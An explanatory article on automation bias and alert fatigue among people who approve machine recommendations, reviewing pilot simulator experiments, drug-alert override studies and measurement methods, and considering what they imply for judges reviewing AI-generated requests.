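# Automation bias and fatigue in people who approve machine recommendations at high volume, and what the evidence predicts for judges

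## What automation bias and reviewer fatigue are, and how to measure a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking other available information. It matters wherever an institution uses software to recommend a decision and requires a person to approve it. For example, a benefits agency's software proposes to stop a payment and an official confirms it, or a coding agent proposes a command and a developer approves it. The person who must approve the recommendation before it takes effect is the reviewer. The institution treats that approval as a safeguard because the reviewer is supposed to notice when the software is wrong.

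The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight, which it requires for systems it classes as high-risk. One passage, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns into questions for hiring software, mentions automation bias and calls for overseers to be aware that they may trust the output too much or follow it without thinking. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, sets a higher standard than awareness. It considers oversight effective only when the human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

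Judges already do something similar to approving machine recommendations when they decide on search warrants. They usually do this ex parte, which means they hear only the side asking for permission. If AI starts to generate the requests, judges would be reviewing machine recommendations, and what psychologists have learned from pilots, doctors and caseworkers would become relevant to courts.

### The vocabulary

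The term "automation bias" comes from aviation psychology research that a group around Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did with NASA in the 1990s. The research included simulator experiments with false engine-fire warnings. The group's 1998 definition, quoted in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka defines two kinds of error in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when they follow the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary indications elsewhere. In an approval queue, approving a bad recommendation is a commission error. Omission errors are harder to see there, because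 a case that the software never flagged never enters the queue.

Automation complacency is an older aviation term for checking a machine too seldom because it has usually worked. Researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias, and some reviews use the terms interchangeably. Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish weak automation bias from strong. In the weak form, which looks much like complacency, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to reach. The bias is strong when the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The UK Post Office scandal, which involved accounting software rather than AI, looks like the strong kind. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how the faulty software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local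 branches, while those who relied on it accepted its errors despite substantial evidence against them.

Alert fatigue and decision fatigue are two further terms with different meanings. Alert fatigue is a falling response to warnings as they become frequent, repetitive or mostly irrelevant. In an approval queue, alert fatigue and automation bias both lead people to approve, although the first involves ignoring the machine and the second obeying it. This is because each request for approval is itself an interruption, and saying yes is the quickest way to get rid of it. Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse or more passive. The claim is disputed, and a drop in quality late in the day can have other explanations, such as harder cases arriving later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that act faster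 than people can check them, is therefore too confident in treating it as established that repeated approval requests wear scrutiny down until review becomes reflexive.

### Trust, time and tiredness

A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation may have trusted the machine too much, had too little time for the item, or become less careful over a long session. These causes look the same to an observer but need different remedies, and an institution that picks the wrong remedy will spend money without fixing the problem.

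The remedies for excess trust are to show reviewers the machine's actual mistakes or to have them form their own view before they see its recommendation. Lack of time needs a different remedy. An official with 400 files and four hours has 36 seconds for each, and training on automation bias does not change that. Only fewer files or more officials would allow more time per file. Decline over a session calls for breaks, rotation or shorter shifts, and it can happen even when reviewers have plenty of time for each file.

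Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish excessive trust from lack of time, arguing that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept of automation bias. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used during the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Evidence suggests that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify targets, they argue, automation bias cannot explain the resulting deaths, and the system was instead used wrongfully or maliciously. This distinction also shifts blame from the reviewer to whoever set the workload.

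It is hard to tell afterwards why a review was quick, since a reviewer who spent four seconds may have had no more time or may have chosen not to use it. An experiment can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If researchers hide the recommendation from half the reviewers and that half spots more errors, seeing the recommendation is causing reviewers to miss errors. If doubling the time per item improves results, that points to workload. To test for fatigue, researchers can put the items in random order and compare the end of a session with its beginning. Without random order, a run of difficult cases late in the session would look like fatigue.

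Reviewers also face a slower decline that rest breaks will not fix. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a capable system erodes the skills that oversight requires, so people are least prepared for the rare events in which their intervention matters most.

### Four numbers and a queue of 1,000

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. The base rate, the share of recommendations that are bad, is 2%. The approval rate is the share of recommendations the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of bad recommendations the reviewer stops, and the false refusal rate is the share of good ones the reviewer stops.

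A perfect reviewer refuses exactly the 20 bad items and approves 98%. A reviewer who refuses 20 items at random, without reading any, also approves 98%, but catches only 0.4 of the 20 bad items on average and catches none in about two queues out of three. The table adds three other reviewers, with average results for each.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Bad items approved | Good items refused |
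|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 20 at random | 98% | 2% | 2% | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Wary | 88.6% | 80% | 10% | 4 | 98 |
| Same skill as the wary one, readier to approve | 98.2% | 42% | 1% | 11.6 | 9.8 |

The algebra is short. Write A for the approval rate, b for the base rate, C for the catch rate and F for the false refusal rate. Then

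A = 1 − [bC + (1 − b)F].

Even someone who knows A and b has one equation with two unknowns, which fits reviewers ranging from superb to useless. The approval rate also depends on how many bad items are in the queue, even if the reviewer's habits stay the same. If the queue has 200 bad items instead of 20, the wary reviewer now approves 76%.

So an approval rate alone cannot show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. Combined with a known base rate, it can, because a reviewer cannot catch more bad recommendations than they refuse. The share caught, C, can therefore be no higher than (1 − A)/b. A reviewer who approves 99.5% of this queue has refused five items and so has caught at most a quarter of the bad ones. But an institution that knows its base rate has already done the harder work of finding out independently which recommendations were bad.

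The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence the person demands before acting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The ability to tell two things apart is written d′, and in the terms used here d′ = z(C) − z(F), where z converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve. For the random refuser, C equals F, so d′ is zero. For both of the last two reviewers it is about 2.1, so they are equally good at spotting a bad recommendation but set different thresholds for refusing one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly describes two imaginary forensic analysts whose results are identical but whose thresholds differ.

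Readiness to approve is not a fault in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that a general leaning towards acceptance improves their results when the AI is more accurate than they are. The table bears this out. Counting both kinds of mistake, the wary reviewer makes 102, the readier one about 21, and the person who approves everything only 20. When bad items are rare, a reviewer can therefore score well on plain accuracy by approving everything. The wary reviewer does better than the readier one only if approving a bad item does at least twelve times as much harm as refusing a good one. That may well be true when a bad approval leads to a search of the wrong house, but it may not be when a mistaken refusal only delays a software update.

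### Finding the catch rate

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which items were bad. One way to find out is to have a second, slower reviewer re-examine a random sample of what the first one approved. This method is sound but slow. The wary reviewer approves 886 items, 4 of them bad, so the second reviewer would have to reread about 220 items for each miss found.

The easier way is to plant known errors in the queue. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 16, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planting also makes errors more common than usual, which inflates the measured catch rate, since people searching images tend to miss rare targets more often than frequent ones.

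Skitka's report contains a good early example of the method. Eighty undergraduates, half of them with an automated aid, did a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always right. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which means they caught about 35%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

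Low catch rates can also mean that the errors were hard to spot, so a comparison group without the aid is needed. On the six events with no prompt, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. This shows that the events were easy to spot and that having the aid made people stop looking. The aid also raised their overall score from about 84 correct responses to 89, which is why institutions buy such aids. The participants were students working for course credit, and no real flight was at risk, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

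A stricter test has each person judge a case alone before seeing the machine's answer, then counts the correct judgments they abandon for wrong advice. Lack of skill cannot explain these errors, because the person had already reached the right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, uses this measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a similar choice for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources.

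### Why people stop checking

The most influential explanation is that attention is limited, and checking the machine competes with the person's other tasks. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of this process. When the machine is usually right, most checks turn up nothing, so the person shifts attention elsewhere. This usually has no bad consequence, which strengthens the habit. A visible failure can interrupt the habit, but such failures are rare with a reliable machine. The account also covers people who look at contrary evidence but fail to take it in, since a person can look at a dial without attending to it.

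In this account, attention starts to drift because the reviewer trusts the aid. The aid's design also matters. According to a summary by Jovchevski and his co-authors, Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias with aids that recommend a specific action than with aids that only support analysis. An approval queue consists entirely of specific recommendations.

Trust seems to explain only part of why people follow a machine's errors. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Later work by Skitka's group found only a weak link between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors, although an earlier study, in which all the relevant information was easy to get, had found a strong one. A sensible reading is that beliefs about the machine determine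 whether people follow its errors when checking is almost effortless, but that the effort required matters more when checking is harder.

Newer evidence fits that reading fairly well. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. Trust remained central, but in one study of dermatologists it explained at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. Workload, time pressure and task difficulty increased over-reliance, while professional experience reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a personnel-selection experiment with 93 people, those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning participants about possible errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility made no significant difference.

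That last result matters because institutions often answer doubts about human review by pointing out that the reviewer is accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. Romeo and Conti judge that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and perhaps dependent on the task.

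A reviewer whose only task is to work through a queue can still be prone to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey tied complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for attention, but a 2017 review that Romeo and Conti draw on also found automation bias in single-task settings and linked it to how hard the machine's output is to verify.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, tended to accept recommendations that matched what they already thought and to doubt those that did not. Romeo and Conti reply that such findings do not account for professionals who say they distrust an AI and follow its wrong advice anyway. That is a fair point, but the three studies still suggest that a reviewer who shares the machine's biases will catch few of the errors they cause, even without undue deference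 to the machine.

The review's authors acknowledge that it covers only English-language journal articles and that its search terms missed several relevant studies. Its list of causes includes workload and time pressure but omits how many hours a reviewer has already spent on the queue, which matters for high-volume work.

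## Pilots and automated cockpit warnings

Pilots were among the first professionals to work with machines that identified problems and recommended responses. They also train in simulators, where researchers can stage false warnings without endangering anyone. As a result, aviation has some of the clearest experiments on automation bias and is one of the few fields where researchers have tested the usual remedies one by one.

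### The false engine fire

The best-known experiment tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. Some failures allowed for an omission error and others for a commission error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

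The false fire warning tested for commission errors. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they could check for an engine fire using five indicators besides the EICAS, the screen that alerts the crew to engine trouble. In flight, the EICAS displayed a fire warning that the other indicators did not support. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

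A pilot with seconds to decide might sensibly act first, because an unnecessary shutdown is usually recoverable and an ignored fire may not be. But the pilots did not endorse this policy when they had time to think. They knew the rule about checking other indicators and did not apply it, so teaching it to them again would probably not have helped much.

Some of the pilots also misremembered what they had seen. When they described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. Researchers therefore cannot tell from interviews whether a pilot never looked at the other indicators or looked and failed to take them in. This is also a problem for any institution that audits its reviewers by asking them to record their reasons, because a reviewer may sincerely write that the file supported the recommendation and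 still be wrong about what the file contained.

The experiment had no comparison group for the false fire, because a pilot without the EICAS could not have followed its message. A separate study described in Aviation Today provides a partial comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

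### What the aid gained and what it cost

The student experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), the source of the earlier example of planted errors, did have an unaided group. Those students missed 3% of the events for which the aid gave no prompt, while students with the aid missed 41%. The aid still improved the overall score. The study's figures imply that, on the 88 events the aid handled properly, students with it made about 83 correct responses and students without it made about 72. On the twelve events it mishandled, students with the aid made about six fewer correct responses than students without it. The aid therefore produced a net gain of about five correct responses, but it would have made things worse overall if a mistake on one of those twelve events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others.

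The aid made no significant difference to how well students did their main task, which was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. Students with the aid also rated the work as just as difficult as the unaided students did. These results fit a little uneasily with the account in which attention moves from checking to other tasks, because the students who stopped watching the gauges didn't seem to shift their attention to anything the experiment could measure.

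Students who said on the questionnaire that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (correlation −0.44). The second result could mean that distrust makes people check the aid, but it could equally mean that people who check find more mistakes and so come to distrust it.

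### Why steady reliability makes people miss failures

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether it matters if the accuracy of a usually correct aid is steady or varies over time. Participants in a simplified flight simulation had to track a target by hand, manage the fuel, and supervise an automated system that monitored the engine gauges, all at once. They were supposed to notice and step in when the automation missed a malfunction.

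For some participants, the automation caught a fixed share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. People who supervised the steady automation detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the varying automation detected about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

When automation's reliability is steady, people get used to not checking it, because nothing in its behaviour prompts them to start again. When its reliability varies, repeated runs of failures remind them to watch the gauges. Tiredness alone cannot explain the result, because both groups had worked for the same length of time and only the steady group did badly. Someone who saw only that group's results, though, might easily have blamed fatigue.

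The effect depended on the extra tasks. In a second experiment, participants had only the automated gauges to supervise, and they detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was steady or varying. Parasuraman and Manzey report in their review that both experts and novices are prone to complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

A detection rate of 33% does not by itself show that anyone was complacent. If a machine is nearly always right and there is other work to do, checking it only occasionally may be a good use of time, and a person who samples sensibly will still miss some failures. But if sensible people working under these conditions catch only a third of the failures, an institution that relies on them to catch failures has a weak safeguard.

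A reviewer whose software is right 98% of the time, week after week, is in something like the steady condition. No institution would make the software worse to keep reviewers alert, but planting errors and removing them before they take effect might have a similar benefit, especially if the errors arrive in unpredictable runs. This experiment did not test that possibility, but it would be a second reason to plant errors, besides measuring the catch rate.

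### False alarms and missed warnings

Warning systems can raise false alarms or miss real problems, and these failures affect people's behaviour differently. Researchers describe the difference with two terms from the psychologist Joachim Meyer. Compliance is how readily a person responds to an alarm, and reliance is how far they trust its silence and don't check the underlying data. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed warnings should mainly reduce reliance.

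Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone. The pilots navigated, searched camera images for targets and watched gauges for system failures, each of which lasted 30 seconds. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of these alarms gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave one false alarm and three misses. The table gives results for periods when the pilots were busy inspecting images.

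| Alarm | System failures detected | Average response time | Time until first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4 s |

Busy pilots with either unreliable alarm detected far fewer failures than those with no alarm. When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure. In the 1993 experiment, too, a poor aid harmed performance when people had something else to do.

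The eye tracking shows how the false alarms delayed pilots. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, nearly as long as pilots with no alarm took after a failure began. Once they looked, they seem to have spent several more seconds making sure that the alarm was real, and by then much of the 30 seconds had passed.

Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked promptly whenever it sounded, but they did not trust it when it was silent. In quieter periods they spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots without an alarm, but this did not help them detect more failures. They also seemed to find fewer of the camouflaged targets in the camera images (61%, compared with 89% for pilots without an alarm), though the difference was only marginally significant because each group had so few pilots.

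Wickens and Colcombe concluded in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that designers should tolerate some false alarms. Their student pilots used an alert that warned of other aircraft on course to pass too close. One version made as many false alarms as misses, and the other made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second version, but their accuracy improved and so did their performance on the flying task they were doing at the same time.

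The two results likely differ for two reasons. First, Wickens and Colcombe's alert was about 75% reliable, above the earlier paper's cutoff of roughly 70% for a useful aid. Second, the tasks differed. A pilot who hesitates before reacting to a distant possible collision can see better where the other aircraft is heading, so a slower response can be more accurate. Waiting has no such benefit when a gauge failure lasts 30 seconds. Lower compliance is therefore harmful mainly when the person ignores the alarm or runs out of time to act on it.

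False alarms are also a bigger problem outside the laboratory. Over half of the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment were real conflicts, but dangerous events are usually rare, and when they are, most of a sensitive alarm's warnings will be false. If one event in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds for 95% of dangerous events and 5% of safe ones, only about 2% of its warnings will be genuine. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false. Doctors who dismiss most of their hospital's drug alerts are responding to a similar mixture of genuine and false warnings.

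Wickens and Colcombe compared a simple on-off alert with one that had an intermediate level for uncertain cases, and found no overall benefit from the extra level. In their first experiment, it sped up responses when the flying task was easy and slowed them down when it was hard. Adding confidence scores to a busy reviewer's queue would therefore probably not help much on its own.

Reviewers in an approval queue end up approving whether they follow the machine's recommendations or ignore its interruptions. Better software strengthens both habits, because it gives reviewers more reason to follow each recommendation and makes a larger share of the approval requests false alarms.

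### Second pilots, training and accountability

The most familiar safeguard in aviation is the second pilot. Skitka's group tested it with 144 students, 96 in two-person crews and 48 working alone. They did a version of the earlier flying task with six wrong instructions and six missing prompts. In the two-person crews, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

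The experiment also tested two other remedies. Researchers told a third of the crews only that they could verify the aid's instructions, and told another third that they must. They gave the remaining crews the same order to verify and explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

Neither the second crew member nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six events without a prompt. Only the explanation of the two errors helped. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must. The trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training had no effect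 on omission errors, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported again when they published the study in 2000.

A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives the person an occasion to remember the training, while a missing prompt means they have to keep checking the gauges without a cue. The students also did the task straight after the training, and the 1993 experiment gives some reason to doubt that the benefit would survive a month of correct instructions.

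The result for two-person crews is surprising because if each student had independently followed 54% of the wrong instructions, and either could have stopped a mistake, a crew would have followed only about 29%. With 48 crews of each kind, an improvement of that size would have been hard to miss. But the two students were not independent, since they saw the same instruction on the same screen and each could assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites earlier work on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In that work, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes as people working alone. A companion study of professional pilots in two-person crews also found automation bias, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

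This counts against the common proposal to require a second signature. A second reviewer who sees both the recommendation and the first reviewer's approval has more reason to assume that someone has checked. Two reviewers who decided separately might do better, but the crew experiment did not test that.

Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots in their experiment accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The same doubt applies to the similar pattern among students, where those who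 felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more of its mistakes.

However, in another experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's demand may add little. Judges and senior officials are in a similar position, so a new rule stating that they are responsible for what they approve would probably affect them less than it would a student with no stake in the task.

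Another remedy is to change what information the aid gives. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) had pilots fly into simulated icing with an aid that either reported where ice was building up or gave commands for responding to it. Both aids improved performance when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots who received commands did worse than those who received reports. A system that presents the facts and lets the reviewer decide what to do may therefore be safer than one that recommends an action for approval, although it would also be slower, and many institutions adopt these systems for speed.

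### How far the cockpit resembles an approval queue

A pilot with a fire warning has seconds to act, and delay may be the most dangerous choice. Most people who approve recommendations on paper can put a file aside without immediate danger, so the pilots' obedience is a poor guide to what an unhurried reviewer would do. It is a better guide for a reviewer whose workload leaves half a minute per file, though that pressure comes from the institution rather than an emergency.

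A bigger difference is that the participants had independent instruments, so the experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The students had gauges that they knew were always right, on the same screen as the aid, and the pilots could check five other signs of fire. An official who reviews a recommendation often has only the facts that the software selected, perhaps in a summary that the software also wrote. Even a very vigilant official might then find nothing that contradicts the recommendation, so training officials to verify is of little use unless they also have independent information to check against.

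Pilots are also on board the aircraft and share the consequences of their mistakes, which ought to make them more careful than someone whose errors harm only strangers. Nobody in the simulators was in danger, so these experiments cannot show how much difference real danger makes. They do show that the habit of caution pilots develop from doing a dangerous job was not enough to make them check a fire warning.

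Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in most queues. The first automated aid Skitka tested was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, and the drone alarms were only 60% reliable. A reviewer who sees one bad recommendation in fifty, or one in a thousand, gets far fewer reminders to be suspicious. The sessions were also short. The first group of students flew for a little over an hour in total, with a break halfway through, so their errors are evidence about deference to a machine but provide very little evidence about how people perform at the end of a full working day.

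## Doctors and drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known dangers. If the new drug could interact badly with one the patient already takes, an alert interrupts the doctor. The alert describes the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. Similar alerts cover allergies, high doses and poor kidney function. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert by placing the order anyway. Some systems require a reason for the override.

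Doctors override most drug-safety alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

### Why some people obey alerts and others ignore them

The same kind of learned expectation could explain why the pilots obeyed a machine and shut down a healthy engine, and why doctors override drug alerts. A person who sees hundreds of similar items learns roughly how many deserve attention, and may then treat the next one based on that expectation without examining it. Pilots learn that cockpit warnings are usually right, while doctors learn that most drug alerts tell them something they already know or something that doesn't apply to the patient.

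Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that doctors may be doing what psychologists call probability matching, which means acting on a signal about as often as acting on it proves useful. This is a poor way to find rare dangers. If 10% of alerts matter and a doctor heeds a random 10% of them, the doctor will catch only a tenth of the dangerous orders.

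If expectations drive the response, people who expect alerts to be accurate should obey them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one dangerous drug. For some patients the software flagged that drug, for others it flagged a safe drug instead, and for the rest it did no checking. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to check every alert against a built-in drug reference.

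The students overrode about 8% of correct alerts. When the alert was false, they withheld the safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% when the software did no checking. They missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases when the software failed to flag it, compared with 49% when they knew nothing was checking for them.

Students know less about drugs than practising doctors do, which probably explains some of their obedience. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners, who may have less training in pharmacology, were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. But they still accepted fewer than 1% of them, so training is unlikely to explain the whole gap between students and working clinicians.

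### Do more alerts cause worse responses?

High override rates are commonly explained by doctors getting too many alerts. Ancker and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. The overload hypothesis is that clinicians have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters. If so, they would accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts. The desensitisation hypothesis is that people stop responding to an alert as they get used to it, so it would work best when it is new.

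The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at community health centres in and around New York. The records included 326,203 drug alerts and about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits per clinician did not affect acceptance.

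These results support part of the overload hypothesis, but only for reminders. Clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that their acceptance rate had little room to fall. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which fits poorly with the hypothesis. The researchers suspect this reflects differences between patients, such as how many drugs they take.

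Repeated reminders may lower the response rate partly because they add to the number of reminders without adding many responses. A clinician who has declined a reminder for a good reason will probably decline it again, and 87.9% of repeats went unheeded when the clinician had overridden the first one. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* shows how the response rate per reminder can therefore be misleading. After a redesign, a reminder appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12, but clinicians still clicked its link 0.67 times per patient, so the response rate per reminder fell from about 60% to 14%.

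Ancker and colleagues found no evidence of desensitisation, but they could test for it on only six new reminders. Acceptance of one, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then declined, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The typical clinician was also receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so any general loss of interest may have set in before the new ones arrived.

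A longer test on a single alert did find a decline. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians who received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Response rates fell by 2.7% with each time period and were still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. According to Ancker and colleagues' summary, they fell from about 50% to about 35% overall. Referrals to the trial fell further, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The physicians may have become used to the alert, but may also have referred the most suitable patients first.

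Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, examined four days of orders by 461 physicians in a large teaching hospital system. The physicians overrode 95.1% of drug-interaction alerts. The number of alerts a physician received had no significant link with how often that physician overrode them, and accounted for about 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03). Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides.

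This conclusion is too strong. The average physician saw only 1.3 alerts a day, or about five during the whole study, which gives a very rough estimate of each physician's override rate. Those rates also varied little, because nearly everyone overrode nearly every alert. The study does show that doctors can override almost every alert even when they receive few, so a heavy daily load cannot be the only cause. It cannot rule out that the doctors had learned over several years that alerts were rarely useful.

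*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* did find a difference between doctors with many alerts and those with few. The alerts concerned drugs that can be risky for people with poor kidney function. Prescribers with more than 20 alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for those with 20 or fewer. But frequent overriding may be a cause of the high volume, because a doctor who keeps prescribing a drug despite the alerts will trigger more of them.

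The strongest evidence that volume matters comes from *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022). The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians and examined one alert, which appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. The odds that physicians responded were 62% lower when they had seen more than 720 reminders and similar alerts in the previous 90 days than when they had seen fewer than 125. That would take a response rate of 38% down to about 19%. The result was much the same after controlling for all fixed differences between physicians, so it does not simply reflect less responsive physicians seeing more alerts.

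However, the number of alerts rose during the study, and the analysis adjusted for characteristics of physicians and patients but not for the date. Some of the decline could therefore come from physicians getting used to the depression alert itself. Physicians with the second-lowest exposure also responded slightly more than those with the lowest, so responses did not fall steadily as exposure rose. A physician who ignored the alert may still have treated the depression.

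High volume over several months therefore probably makes doctors less responsive to reminders. Whether it has the same effect on their response to drug alerts is unclear, mostly because doctors already override so many of them. None of these studies increased the number of useful alerts while holding the number of useless ones steady, so they cannot separate the effect of volume from that of irrelevance. They also provide no evidence about decision fatigue, because they did not compare doctors' responses at the start and end of a shift.

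There is some evidence that an alert's relevance affects whether clinicians accept it more than long exposure does. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns an alert for patients whose genes affect how they process certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts overall, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, which suggests that they were using what they knew about the patient.

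### How long doctors look at an alert

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's health system. Clinicians closed 67% of alerts about inpatients and 39% of alerts about outpatients in under three seconds. They spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient-safety alerts and 2.6 seconds on other kinds. The researchers could not time drug-interaction alerts, which doctors may treat differently.

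Three seconds is enough to recognise a familiar message and decide that it doesn't apply, but probably not enough to read an unfamiliar one and check the patient's record. The timings cannot show which the clinicians were doing. When the health system introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, clinicians spent a median of ten seconds on it for the first two months and six seconds from the third month onwards. They may have been paying less attention by then, or they may have learned where to click.

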